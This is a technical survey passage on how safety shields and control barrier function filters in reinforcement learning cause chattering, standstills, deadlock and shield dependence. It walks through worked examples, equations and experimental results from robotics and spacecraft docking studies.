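Agents don't always keep proposing actions that the shield has to correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes an agent that plans the path of a drifting car. The filter changed the agent's proposals heavily early in training and much less later. The agent's task also included staying on the path, so it probably had little to gain from proposals the filter would change. This evidence comes from three example episodes and doesn't give an overall rate of intervention.

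### How chattering starts

Suppose a cart moves along a track with positions 0 to 10, and its reward is its position. The policy always commands +1. When that would take the cart past 10, a backup controller commands −1 instead.

| Step | Position | Proposed action | Executed action | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +1 | +1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | +1 | +1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | +1 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | +1 | +1 | 10 |
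| 5 | 10 | +1 | −1 | 9 |

At position 10 the backup pushes the cart away from the limit. At 9 the shield does not intervene, so the policy pushes the cart back. The executed action keeps switching between +1 and −1, which is called *chattering*. The cart's average position is 9.5, although it could have stayed at 10.

If the shield projected the action instead, and 0 were a permitted action, the cart would stop at 10. The shield would then intervene at every step rather than every other step. A shield that chatters can therefore have a lower intervention rate than one that doesn't.

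An agent that trains with this backup and records its proposals can learn to stop the chattering, because at position 10 a proposal of 0 earns more than a proposal of +1. But it has to learn a policy that changes abruptly between positions 9 and 10, which an agent trained without the shield has had no reason to learn.

Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, show a similar problem with a simulated rocket that has one second to reach a landing pad. Reachability analysis finds all the states from which the rocket can still reach the pad in time, and produces a backup controller that steers towards it, always using full thrust in one direction or the other. The simplest filter uses an ordinary controller until the rocket reaches the boundary of these states, then switches to the backup. This switching produces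 a series of sharp spikes in thrust.

Their second filter also waits for the boundary, but then picks the acceptable action closest to the one the ordinary controller proposed. The third starts correcting earlier. It uses a function $V$ that is negative when the rocket can still reach the pad and zero at the boundary, and requires

$$\dot V\le-\gamma V.$$

This is the control barrier function (CBF) condition with $h=-V$ and $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, so a smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter more cautious.

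Smoother filters generally led to a lower total cost, which combined control effort with distance from the pad. For the third filter, the cost was very high when $\gamma$ was small, lowest when $\gamma$ was about 1, and slightly higher beyond that. With a large $\gamma$, the rocket followed the ordinary controller to the boundary and then needed corrections that added heavily to the cost. An agent that learned to minimise this cost would have a reason to stay away from the boundary, unlike the cart in task B.

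### When the action barely affects the barrier

Chattering can also occur with an ordinary CBF filter, even though it makes only the smallest correction needed. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, trace this to states in which the action has almost no immediate effect on the barrier function $h$. They split the rate of change of $h$ into two parts:

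$$\dot h=L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u.$$

The first part doesn't depend on the action $u$, and $L_gh(x)$ is the effect of the action on $h$. In their simulation, based on data from a real quadrotor, the state consists of a position $x_1$ and a velocity $x_2$, and the barrier function is $h=1-1.31x_1^2-4x_2^2$. The action changes the velocity directly, so its effect on $h$ is

$$L_gh(x)=-144.7\,x_2.$$

When the velocity is zero, the action has no effect on $h$, so inside the safe set every action satisfies the CBF condition and the filter passes on whatever the policy proposes. In continuous time, the filter would react as soon as the velocity started to change. But a computer holds each action until the next sample, and by then the system may have left the safe set while still moving very slowly. The filter then has to raise $h$ with an action that barely affects it, so the action must be very large.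 Halving the velocity doubles the required action. This action can reverse the direction of travel, and the next correction then has to point the other way.

In the simulation, the policy always proposed −0.1. The filter's output jumped between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set, even with sampling every millisecond.

Brunke and colleagues tested three mitigations. The first adds a term to the filter's objective:

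$$\tfrac12\|u-\pi(x)\|^2+\frac{r}{2\|L_gh(x)\|^2}\,\|u-\pi_{\text{safe}}(x)\|^2.$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the action the policy proposes, $\pi_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the action of a backup controller, and $r$ is a weight. As the effect of the action shrinks, the second term grows and the filter follows the backup more closely, until the backup takes over completely when the effect is practically zero. The second mitigation shifts or rotates the safe set so that the system doesn't settle where the effect vanishes. The third replaces the curved safe set with one that has several flat sides. Each side has its own barrier function, and the designer chooses the sides so that the action always affects all of them.

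In one experiment, a real miniature quadrotor had to avoid hitting the floor while its policy always supplied 5% less thrust than it needed to hover. With the standard safety filter, the thrust jumped between 14% below and 37% above the hovering level, and the quadrotor left the safe set.

| Mitigation | Result on the quadrotor | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Extra term in the objective | Thrust stayed between 0.16% below and 2% above hovering thrust while chattering | The system may never leave the backup's control |
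| Rotated safe set | No chattering | The designer must find the problem states and verify the new set |
| Safe set with flat sides | No chattering | A large part of the original safe set is lost |

With either the extra term or the flat-sided set, the quadrotor stayed inside the original safe set, although it briefly left the smaller flat-sided set. With the rotated set, it ended up hovering safely inside. Brunke and colleagues recommend the extra term when finding the problem states takes too much computation, as it can for systems with many state variables.

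### Looking several steps ahead

A predictive filter normally minimises only the next correction. It therefore lets the system get very close to the boundary and then has to make a large correction, which can drive the system back inside and start the cycle again. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, include later corrections in the objective:

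$$J_M=\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}w(j)\,\big\|\pi(x_{j|k})-u_{j|k}\big\|^2.$$

At time $k$, the filter predicts the state $x_{j|k}$ and plans the action $u_{j|k}$ for $j$ steps ahead. It counts $M$ corrections, and setting $M=1$ gives the ordinary filter. The experiments used the weight $w(j)=0.85^j$, so later corrections counted for less. To estimate the policy's future proposals, the program runs the policy on a model of the system for $M$ steps. The safety constraints and the guarantee stay the same.

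Squaring the corrections favours several small ones over one large one. Ignoring the weights, a single correction of 4 adds 16 to the total, while four corrections of 1 add 4. The filter therefore tends to intervene earlier and more gently.

Earlier work had described chattering only in words, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also proposed ways to measure it. To calculate their main measure, the *input rate*, they divide each change in the executed action by the length of the time step, then take the square root of the sum of the squares. They also record the largest single correction. They measure intervention by the total size of the corrections and the number of steps on which the correction is at least 10% of the executed action.

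They tested each filter in five flights of a small drone. The controller tried to fly the drone 1.5 metres to either side, and the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres. The last column is for the ordinary filter with a common smoothing term that penalises changes from one action to the next.

| Average per flight | No filter | $M=1$ | $M=2$ | $M=5$ | $M=10$ | $M=1$ with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
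| Input rate | 2.59 | 30.26 | 23.21 | 13.69 | 6.18 | 15.86 |
| Total size of corrections | none | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.03 | 2.67 |
| Largest correction | none | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Steps with a correction, out of 497 | none | 76 | 81 | 175 | 194 | 299 |

With the multi-step filter at $M=10$, the input rate fell by 80%, and the drone's swing near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The filter intervened on more than twice as many steps, but its corrections were smaller in total. The smoothing term also reduced chattering, but it made the filter intervene on 60% of steps. In a simulation, it changed the actions of a controller that was moving quickly but safely, whereas the multi-step filter did not.

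The drone used a conventional controller, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested PPO and SAC policies on a simulated cart-pole, along with a conventional controller. Compared with the ordinary filter, the multi-step filter lowered the input rate by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. The ordinary filter chattered even with an accurate model. The researchers chose starting states from which the controllers would have broken the constraints, so the reductions would probably be smaller in normal use.

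The filter adds computation. In the cart-pole tests, each decision took 7% longer with $M=2$, 22% longer with $M=5$ and 60% longer with $M=10$. The filter also needs a policy that it can simulate, so it can't work directly with a human pilot, though it could use an approximation of the pilot's behaviour.

### What chattering costs and what smoother filters give up

Rapid switching wears out motors and other actuators (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025, *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*). It also wastes energy, as the rocket's thrust spikes show. Thumm and colleagues add that sudden braking is uncomfortable for people nearby and strains the robot, which also needs time to recover from a full stop. Fast switching can also make the shield's model less accurate if engineers fitted the model to data with slower changes.

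An obvious remedy is to smooth the shield's output. But if a robot has to brake now, smoothing the command afterwards delays the braking and can break the safety guarantee. Liu and colleagues instead include the smoothing in the safety calculation. The system receives a smoothed action $u_f$, which follows a command $\nu$ with a delay:

$$\dot u_f=\frac{1}{\tau}(\nu-u_f).$$

A larger $\tau$ makes the action change more slowly. The filter treats $u_f$ as part of the state and chooses $\nu$ so that the smoothed action satisfies the safety condition. It also limits how fast $u_f$ can change. The guarantee holds only if, at every moment, some command satisfies all these conditions. The designer also has several settings to tune.

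The new filter gave the smoothest steering when a simulated vehicle had to go around a circular obstacle. Giving an ordinary CBF filter a penalty on steering changes barely improved smoothness, and from one starting direction it left the filter with no solution. A similar penalty worked better in the drone experiment, so its usefulness seems to depend on the system.

The smoother shield that Cao and colleagues used in their cart-pole experiment is called AutoSafe. It blends the policy's action $a$ with the backup's action:

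$$\tilde a=(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,a^{\text{safe}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^p-1}.$$

The safety margin $m$ is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at the boundary, so the backup's share $\lambda$ grows from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the boundary. The agent learns the sharpness $p$ along with its policy. At a margin of 0.5, the backup's share is 38% with $p=1$ and 8% with $p=5$. The blend also reduces exploration noise near the boundary. The policy's learning signal is multiplied by $1-\lambda$, so it disappears only when the backup has full control.

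Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with abrupt switching to the same kind of backup, using SAC and five random seeds. The table shows the mean return, where higher is better.

| Task | Abrupt switching | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 384.5 | 477.7 |
| Blood glucose control | −124.0 | −131.2 |
| 3D quadrotor | 17.5 | 740.8 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 |

AutoSafe had no violations on any task, while abrupt switching averaged 50 on the quadrotor. AutoSafe's gain in return over abrupt switching was also by far the largest on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, returns varied so much between seeds that the difference means little, and on glucose control abrupt switching had a slightly higher return.

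AutoSafe makes behaviour smoother, but it changes the agent's actions even when they are safe. A poor backup therefore affects the agent over a much larger area than it would with abrupt switching. The agent can reduce this effect by learning a larger $p$, and on the cart-pole it did so as the target moved further from the backup's own target. But a larger $p$ also delays the blending until the system is closer to the boundary, which makes the change of control more abrupt.

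## When a shielded agent gets stuck

A shield only has to prevent unsafe states, and a robot can meet that requirement without ever reaching its goal. An agent can get stuck in three ways. It can reach a state in which the shield allows no action, stand still because the shield cancels the movement it proposes, or circle without getting closer to its goal. Unlike chattering, these standstills and loops don't come from a shield turning on and off, so they can occur even with a smooth filter.

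Roboticists usually say a robot is in deadlock when it is safe but makes no further progress. Researchers who compute discrete shields often use "deadlock" to mean a state with no available action, as in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022).

### States with no safe action

Suppose a car is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 10 metres per second. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop. Every action now ends in a crash, so a strict shield cannot allow any of them. The shield should have intervened earlier, while the car could still stop.

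A shield computed from a game prevents the agent from getting stuck by keeping the system in the winning region, where at least one safe action always exists. Melcer and colleagues define a shield as valid only if it can never lead the agents to a state with no available action. This guarantee depends on the starting state and the model.

Shields that tolerate some risk can block every action even when the model is correct. Suppose a robot on slippery ground has three actions, which keep it safe with probabilities of 95%, 92% and 80%. A fixed threshold of 99% rules out all three. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then falls back on the least risky actions. Another solution is a relative threshold, which compares each action with the best one available:

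$$\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{\max_{a'}p_{\text{safe}}(s,a')}\ \ge\ \lambda.$$

The ratios for the three actions are 1, 0.97 and 0.84, so with $\lambda=0.9$ the shield allows the first two. The best action always has a ratio of 1, so the shield allows at least one action for any $\lambda$ up to 1.

*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) uses the same idea in a shield that neural networks learn from experience. The shield divides each action's safety score by the highest score in that state and allows the actions whose result is above 0.5.

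A relative threshold always leaves the agent an action, but it doesn't limit how dangerous that action can be. If the best action were only 10% likely to keep the robot safe, the shield would still allow it. Melcer and colleagues therefore focus on environments in which every state has a safe action. They note that this is generally true of environments without momentum, unlike the car's.

### How a robot comes to a standstill

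A robot can also stop while it still has plenty of safe actions. Take a point robot that controls its velocity $u$ directly and wants to reach $(3,0)$. Its policy proposes

$$k(x)=(3,0)-x,$$

so it heads straight for the goal and slows down as it gets closer. A disc of radius 1 around the origin is forbidden, and the barrier function is $h=\lVert x\rVert^2-1$. Since the gradient of $h$ is $2x$, the control barrier function (CBF) condition is

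$$2x^\top u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h).$$

At $(-1,0)$ the robot touches the disc, with the goal directly behind it. The policy outputs $(4,0)$. Here $h=0$ and the gradient is $(-2,0)$, so the condition becomes $-2u_1\ge0$, which means the robot may not move right. The closest permitted velocity to $(4,0)$ is $(0,0)$. The robot stops, and since its position no longer changes, the policy keeps outputting the same velocity. Moving up or down would be safe, but the filter only computes the smallest correction and has no information about the goal.

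With $\alpha(h)=h$, the filter slows the robot gradually as it approaches the disc. At $(-2,0)$ the filter has already cut the robot's speed from 5 to 0.75, and the robot keeps slowing down from there.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, derive a general condition for such unwanted *equilibria*, which are states where the filtered system stays put although it hasn't reached its goal. For this robot, the condition is that $x$ lies on the boundary and

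$$k(x)=\delta\,\nabla h(x)\quad\text{for some }\delta<0.$$

In other words, the policy must propose driving straight into the obstacle. At $(-1,0)$ this condition holds with $\delta=-2$. Changing $\alpha$ or choosing another barrier function for the same safe set doesn't remove the equilibrium. A more cautious filter only makes the robot approach it more slowly.

### Whether a small disturbance frees the robot

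Suppose a gust of wind moves the robot around the disc by an angle $\theta$, to $(-\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$. The filter still removes the part of the proposed velocity that points into the disc, but the part along the edge remains. It changes the angle at the rate

$$\dot\theta=3\sin\theta.$$

This is positive for any angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so the robot slides further away from the standstill. If the gust moves it by only 0.01 radians, it takes about 1.9 units of time to reach a point where it can drive straight to the goal. The standstill is therefore an unstable equilibrium called a *saddle point*, which attracts the robot from some directions and repels it in others. Only a robot that starts exactly on the line behind the disc ends up there, and in practice sensor noise or exploration would push it off that line.

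No ordinary continuous controller can avoid this problem completely. Some paths to the goal pass above the disc and others pass below it, so there must be a starting point in between from which the robot does neither. Mestres and colleagues cite a 1987 topological result which implies that, with a bounded obstacle, no safe controller of this kind reaches the goal from every starting point. A designer can at best limit the problem to a single unstable equilibrium.

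A small change to the policy makes the standstill much worse. Let the robot correct its vertical position $k$ times as strongly as its horizontal position, so that it proposes $(3-x_1,\ -kx_2)$. Along the edge of the disc, the angle now changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta=\sin\theta\,\big(3-(k-1)\cos\theta\big).$$

Close to $(-1,0)$ this is about $(4-k)\theta$. If $k>4$, the disturbance shrinks and the robot returns to the standstill. With $k=6$, it returns from anywhere on the edge within 53 degrees of that point. Two new saddle points appear at that angle, at $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$. This agrees with a theorem by Mestres and colleagues. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, apart from borderline cases, the number of unwanted equilibria is odd, with one more saddle point than stable equilibria. Without the disc, the policy with $k=6$ would reach the goal from everywhere, so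 testing it without the filter wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Stable standstills and the shape of the obstacle

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that stable standstills can occur even with a single round obstacle. The paper's controller combines the task and the filter in one optimisation problem. For the task, it tries to reduce a *control Lyapunov function* $V$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The controller must always satisfy the safety constraint, but it may fail to reduce $V$ if it accepts a penalty. When the two requirements conflict, the robot stays safe and stops making progress.

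In their example, the goal is the origin and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 around $(0,3)$. The function is $V=3x_1^2+0.5x_2^2$, so horizontal errors count six times as much as vertical ones. Robots that come from above get stuck on top of the disc at $(0,4.5)$, and so does a robot that starts well to the side, at $(4,4)$.

The stability of such a point depends on whether the contour of $V$ through it, the curve along which $V$ is constant, bends more sharply there than the obstacle. The contour through $(0,4.5)$ bends like a circle of radius 0.75, more sharply than the disc. A robot that slides to either side along the disc therefore moves to higher $V$, and the controller brings it back. In the earlier example with equal corrections in both directions, the contour through $(-1,0)$ is a circle of radius 4 and the disc has radius 1, so sliding to either side takes the robot to lower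 $V$.

A flatter obstacle makes a stable standstill more likely. For any positive $k$, the earlier robot would slide along a long straight wall until it was level with the goal, then stop there. A dent in the obstacle holds the robot even more firmly. In an example from Mestres and colleagues, the robot gets stuck in the dent of a peanut-shaped obstacle whatever gains the designer chooses for the two directions. In another example, with a hook-shaped obstacle and only one control input, a stable standstill exists for every linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter. A nonlinear controller might still avoid it.

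Reis and colleagues propose rotating $V$ as the robot approaches the boundary, so that its slope never lines up with the direction into the obstacle. They prove that this removes every equilibrium on the boundary if the robot can push in all directions and the contours of $V$ aren't circles. In simulation, the robot reached the goal from every starting point in the earlier example. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it only rules out equilibria on the boundary. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria of such combined controllers for a broader class of systems and proposes another modified program. Combined controllers can also stop the robot away from any obstacle, whereas a plain CBF filter creates equilibria only on the boundary.

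### Circling without progress

Mestres and colleagues prove that a filtered system in the plane has no *limit cycles* (closed loops that the system can follow forever) if the designer sets $\alpha(h)=ah$ with a large enough $a$. Any path that stays within a limited area then ends at the goal or at an unwanted equilibrium.

This is no longer true in three dimensions. In the counterexample, the unfiltered system spirals around the $x_1$-axis as it approaches the goal at the origin. The obstacle is a sphere of radius 1 centered at $(2,0,0)$. On the far side of the sphere, the filter cancels the motion towards the goal but leaves the rotation, so the system can circle the axis forever at $x_1=2.4$, on a ring of radius 0.92. Changing $\alpha$ or the barrier function doesn't remove the loop.

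With these numbers, the loop is unstable. If the system is disturbed slightly towards the goal, it slides around the sphere and reaches the origin. If it is disturbed in the other direction, it moves to the far end of the sphere at $(3,0,0)$ and stops there permanently.

A filtered system can also keep moving further away while remaining safe. Mestres and colleagues prove that any linear system with fewer control inputs than state variables has some safe set in which this happens from certain starting points, whatever the controller does.

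### Training the controller and filter together

The controller helps determine whether a standstill is stable, so a designer can train the controller with the filter in place. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) do this for linear systems with linear controllers $u=-Kx$ in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. Their program jointly adjusts the gains $K$, the slope of $\alpha$, and a matrix that sets how much the filter avoids corrections in each direction.

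The matrix lets the filter deflect the robot instead of stopping it. In the unit disc example, the ordinary filter turns the proposal $(4,0)$ into $(0,0)$. A filter weighted toward diagonal corrections could turn it into $(0,-2)$, which is just as safe and moves the robot down along the disc. The unwanted equilibrium would move to another point on the edge rather than disappear, because a single bounded obstacle always leaves at least one such equilibrium. Changing the slope of $\alpha$ can't remove equilibria, so removing any would require changing the gains or the matrix.

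The program simulates the filtered system from 512 random starting points at a time and reduces the average of

$$\lVert x(T)\rVert^2+0.1\int_0^T\lVert x(t)\rVert^2\,dt,$$

where the goal is the origin and $T$ is the length of the simulation. A robot that gets stuck has a high cost because it stays away from the goal. Each update also has to satisfy a stability condition on the unfiltered controller. Chen and colleagues prove that if the first controller would reach the goal without obstacles, every later one would too, so the designer can stop training at any point.

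They tested the method in three simulations with a point robot in the plane.

| Task | Unwanted equilibria before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a disc | Two, one of them stable | None observed |
| Avoid one round obstacle | A stable one on the obstacle | Apparently one, unstable |
| Avoid five ellipses inside a box | Three stable, one unstable | Only unstable ones |

After training, all the simulated paths stayed safe and reached the goal. In the third task, the program combined all the constraints into a single smooth barrier function. Combining them makes the safe set slightly smaller but avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step.

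The method isn't guaranteed to remove every stable equilibrium. The theory only shows that training gets close to a point where small changes no longer help, and a stable equilibrium that attracts few of the sampled starting points would add little to the cost. The simulations also don't include neural network policies or real robots. Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear systems and controllers to future work. The method can't help with the hook-shaped obstacle because every linear controller it could choose leaves a stable equilibrium, and the matrix has no effect there because the system has only one control input.

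### Deadlock between several agents

Two robots can block each other even when neither would get stuck alone. Suppose they start at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, want to swap places, and have to stay at least 1 unit apart. The first robot's position minus the second's starts at $(-6,0)$ and has to reach $(6,0)$ without entering a disc of radius 1 around the origin, which is the same problem the single robot had. If one filter corrects both robots equally, they stop 1 unit apart, facing each other. A small sideways push frees them in open space, but they stay stuck permanently in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other.

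*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses a program separate from its safety filter to detect and resolve deadlock. When the program detects a deadlock, it replaces the robots' goal-seeking controller with one designed to resolve it, and the safety filter still checks every command. If the robots have already collided, the program instead sets their speeds to zero and turns them until they are at least 0.4 metres apart. It then restores their speed, for example to 0.4 metres per second.

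Agents that can't communicate have an additional problem, because whether an action is safe may depend on what the others do at the same moment. Suppose two robots reach a crossing and each can enter or wait. The result is unsafe only if both enter. A central shield can allow the other three combinations, but separate shields for each robot must permit only actions that are safe in every combination.

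The 2022 algorithm by Melcer and colleagues starts from one safe combination, such as both robots waiting. It then adds "enter" for the first robot, which is safe because the second is waiting. Adding "enter" for the second robot would allow both to enter, so the algorithm rejects it, and the first robot gets the right of way. Both robots always have a safe action, but if the first robot never uses the crossing or never leaves it, the second can wait forever without violating the specification.

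In the experiments, agents with separate shields never violated the safety specification, and their average return was about the same as that of agents with a central shield. The similar return suggests that right of way rarely blocked the agents completely. But average return is an indirect measure of deadlock, because a few stuck episodes may barely change it.

### Whether agents learn to avoid getting stuck

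An agent that trains behind a shield and records its proposals has an incentive to avoid standstills, because they lower its return. It can often avoid them with a small change to its proposal. At $(-1,0)$, the filter removes only the horizontal part of the proposed velocity, so a proposal of $(4,1)$ moves the robot up at speed 1, while $(4,0)$ leaves it still. If reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return, $(4,1)$ is the better proposal.

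The agent may not discover this if its reward comes only at the goal. Exploration noise pushes the robot off an unstable standstill, so some episodes succeed. At a stable one, the robot returns after small deviations, and if no episode reaches the goal, the agent has no reason to prefer one proposal over another. A reward for being close to the goal doesn't always help. To get around a wide wall, the robot first has to move away from the goal, so an agent with a low discount factor $\gamma$ may prefer to stay where it is.

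Experiments offer some indirect evidence that agents learn to avoid getting stuck when a filter overrides their actions. In *CBF-RL* (2025), agents that trained with a filter in a simulated world with obstacles learned quickly and performed well with the filter on. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, a car had to drive past pillars to a goal, and the filters made little difference to its return. Frequent standstills would have lowered the return in both cases.

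Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, more directly compared agents trained with and without a filter. A simulated robot had to get past one obstacle to reach a goal in an arena 1.5 metres wide. It earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for a collision, which didn't end the episode. The researchers trained SAC agents with ten random seeds for 5 million steps each. Agents that had the filter throughout training learned to reach the goal, while those given it only after training mostly avoided the obstacle but never reached the goal.

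This doesn't show that agents have to train with a filter to avoid getting stuck behind it, because the agents trained without the filter hadn't learned to reach the goal. Guerrier and colleagues attribute that failure to the repeated penalties for staying in the collision zone. A fairer test would start with agents that already reach the goal, add the filter, and count how often they stop before and after further training. The filter's design also made standstills less likely. It could correct both the robot's speed and its turning, but a change in speed carried a weight of 500, against 1 for a change in turning rate, so the filter was strongly biased toward steering over braking.

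## What happens when the shield is removed

If one cart has learned to propose a speed of 4 in task B and another a speed of 10, they behave the same under the speed cap, so the designer has to test them without the cap to tell them apart.

Some designers never plan to remove the shield. Oh and colleagues' optimality proof covers only the agent and the filter together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on training robots for an adversarial game, calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training, because the policy learns to cooperate with it. But a shield can fail, and it can be too slow for the finished system. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured 16.9 milliseconds per step for a filter that coordinates 20 robots, a third of the time available for each decision, while each robot's own policy needed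 0.6 milliseconds.

### How to measure dependence

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the shield to be safe and successful. To test this, they run the same trained policy with and without the shield. If $M$ is a score such as the share of successful episodes, the drop is

$$D=M_{\text{with shield}}-M_{\text{without shield}}.$$

A large drop doesn't prove that training with a shield caused the problem, because a shield can also help an agent that has never used one, for example by braking for a pilot that always arrives too fast. A fair test therefore needs a control group of agents trained on the same reward without the shield. The difference between the two groups' drops shows how much training with the shield contributed.

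The choice of score matters too, because an agent can keep completing its task while breaking every safety rule. The test also needs agents from many training runs. A thousand test episodes with one agent give a precise result for that agent, but training with another random seed might have led to a different result.

How often a shield intervenes partly predicts what will happen when it is removed. If the shield never intervenes in an episode, removing it would change nothing in that episode. But frequent interventions don't necessarily mean the agent would be unsafe without the shield, because a cautious shield may override safe actions. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments, a shield intervened on 135 steps per episode, yet the same agents broke the safety rules on only about one step per episode without it.

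### Spacecraft docking with four types of shield

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, shield and training configuration. They tested each agent in 100 episodes with the shield and 100 without it.

In the easiest task, the agent has to keep a pendulum within about 1 radian of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, one in a plane and one in three dimensions, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches and is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

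The docking experiments used two types of shield, each in two versions. A *simplex* shield hands control to a backup controller when the agent proposes an unsafe action, which is a form of replacement. An *active set-invariance filter* (ASIF) makes the smallest correction that satisfies a set of barrier conditions, which is a form of projection. The *explicit* version of each type uses a formula for the safe set, while the *implicit* version simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the system safe. The pendulum experiments used only the implicit simplex shield.

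Most pendulum agents didn't need their shield. PPO agents that trained with it and recorded the actions they proposed earned 988 out of a possible 1,000 both with and without it, and the shield never intervened in the tests. The exception was PPO agents that recorded the executed actions instead, which earned 851 with the shield and 307 without it. Their unshielded episodes ended after 65 steps on average because the pendulum had tipped too far. SAC agents that recorded executed actions earned 985 either way. This difference between PPO and SAC fits the earlier calculation that recording executed actions biases PPO's updates.

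The next table shows the share of successful episodes for PPO agents in two-dimensional docking. The first number in each cell is with the shield and the second is without it.

| Training | Explicit simplex | Implicit simplex | Explicit ASIF | Implicit ASIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 0.60 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.61 → 0.37 | 0.49 → 0.20 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
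| Shield, no penalty | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.73 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 0.95 → 0.77 |
| Shield, executed action recorded | 0 → 0 | 0.02 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

When Hamilton and colleagues removed the implicit simplex shield, success fell from 0.92 to 0.34. For agents trained with a penalty for interventions, it fell from 0.73 to 0.46. Hamilton and colleagues count both groups as dependent on the shield and write that only agents trained with a shield can become dependent.

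However, the top row shows that agents that had never trained with the implicit simplex shield also did much worse without it, with success falling from 0.73 to 0.27. Their drop was 0.47, compared with 0.58 for agents that had trained with the shield and no penalty, so training with the shield accounts for only about 0.11 of the 0.58 drop. Without the shield, the shield-trained agents even docked slightly more often than the others.

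The evidence for dependence is stronger with the ASIF shields, where the drop was about 0.48 larger for the shield-trained agents than for the control group. An ASIF holds a speeding spacecraft close to the speed limit instead of handing it to a backup controller, so an agent loses little by proposing too much speed.

Violation rates show the effect of removing the shield more clearly than success rates do. Without the implicit simplex shield, agents trained with it but with no penalty broke the speed limit on about 84% of steps, compared with 45% for agents that had never used a shield. With the shield on during training, the shield-trained agents could fly at any speed and still arrive slowly enough to dock.

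### The size of the penalty and leaks in the shield

Agents that trained without a shield but were penalised for violations did equally well with and without one. Penalising interventions was less reliable, perhaps because the penalty was so small. Agents lost at least 0.1 reward for each step of speeding but only 0.001 for each intervention. With the implicit simplex shield, agents penalised for interventions still triggered about 108 per episode, losing a total of 0.11, compared with the reward of 1 for a successful docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

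They recommend the explicit simplex shield, whose agents showed almost no drop in success. They attribute this to the shield intervening only at the last moment, which gives the agent more freedom to explore. Another possible cause is that the shield apparently didn't enforce the speed limit on agents that trained without a penalty. With the shield on, these agents had an average return of −22.5 in two-dimensional docking. Interventions alone could account for only about −0.24 of that, so most of it must have come from speeding.

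A leaky shield could accidentally make an agent less dependent on it. Hamilton and colleagues list the speeding penalty for all their punished configurations, so an agent behind a leaky shield could still incur that penalty and learn to slow down. The implicit simplex shield seems to have enforced the speed limit in two dimensions, where the agents' return with the shield on was positive. Those agents would have received only the much smaller intervention penalty.

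The three-dimensional results fit this explanation. Agents trained with the implicit simplex shield and an intervention penalty docked in 89% of episodes with the shield on and 92% with it off. They broke the speed limit on about one step per unshielded episode. But this type of shield seems to have let unsafe actions through in this task, since the agents trained without a penalty had a return of −33.3 with the shield on. So this result doesn't show that a penalty of 0.001 is enough to prevent dependence on a reliable shield.

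The implicit ASIF was unusable in three dimensions. It intervened on every step. Agents that had trained without a shield and were penalized for violations docked in 80% of episodes without it, but in only 3% with it on. When the shield itself prevents success, comparing performance with and without it can't tell us much about whether agents depend on it.

### Random seeds and algorithms

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents *sometimes* become dependent, and that the random seed decides which ones do. They point to the large standard deviations in the results of the dependent groups. For success, however, the standard deviation follows from the average, because each episode either succeeds or fails. If the success rate is $p$, the standard deviation is

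$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

With $p=1/3$, the standard deviation over all episodes is 0.47, whether every agent docks in a third of its episodes or a third of the agents always dock and the rest never do. The random seed may well affect how often an agent docks, but showing this would require separate results for each agent.

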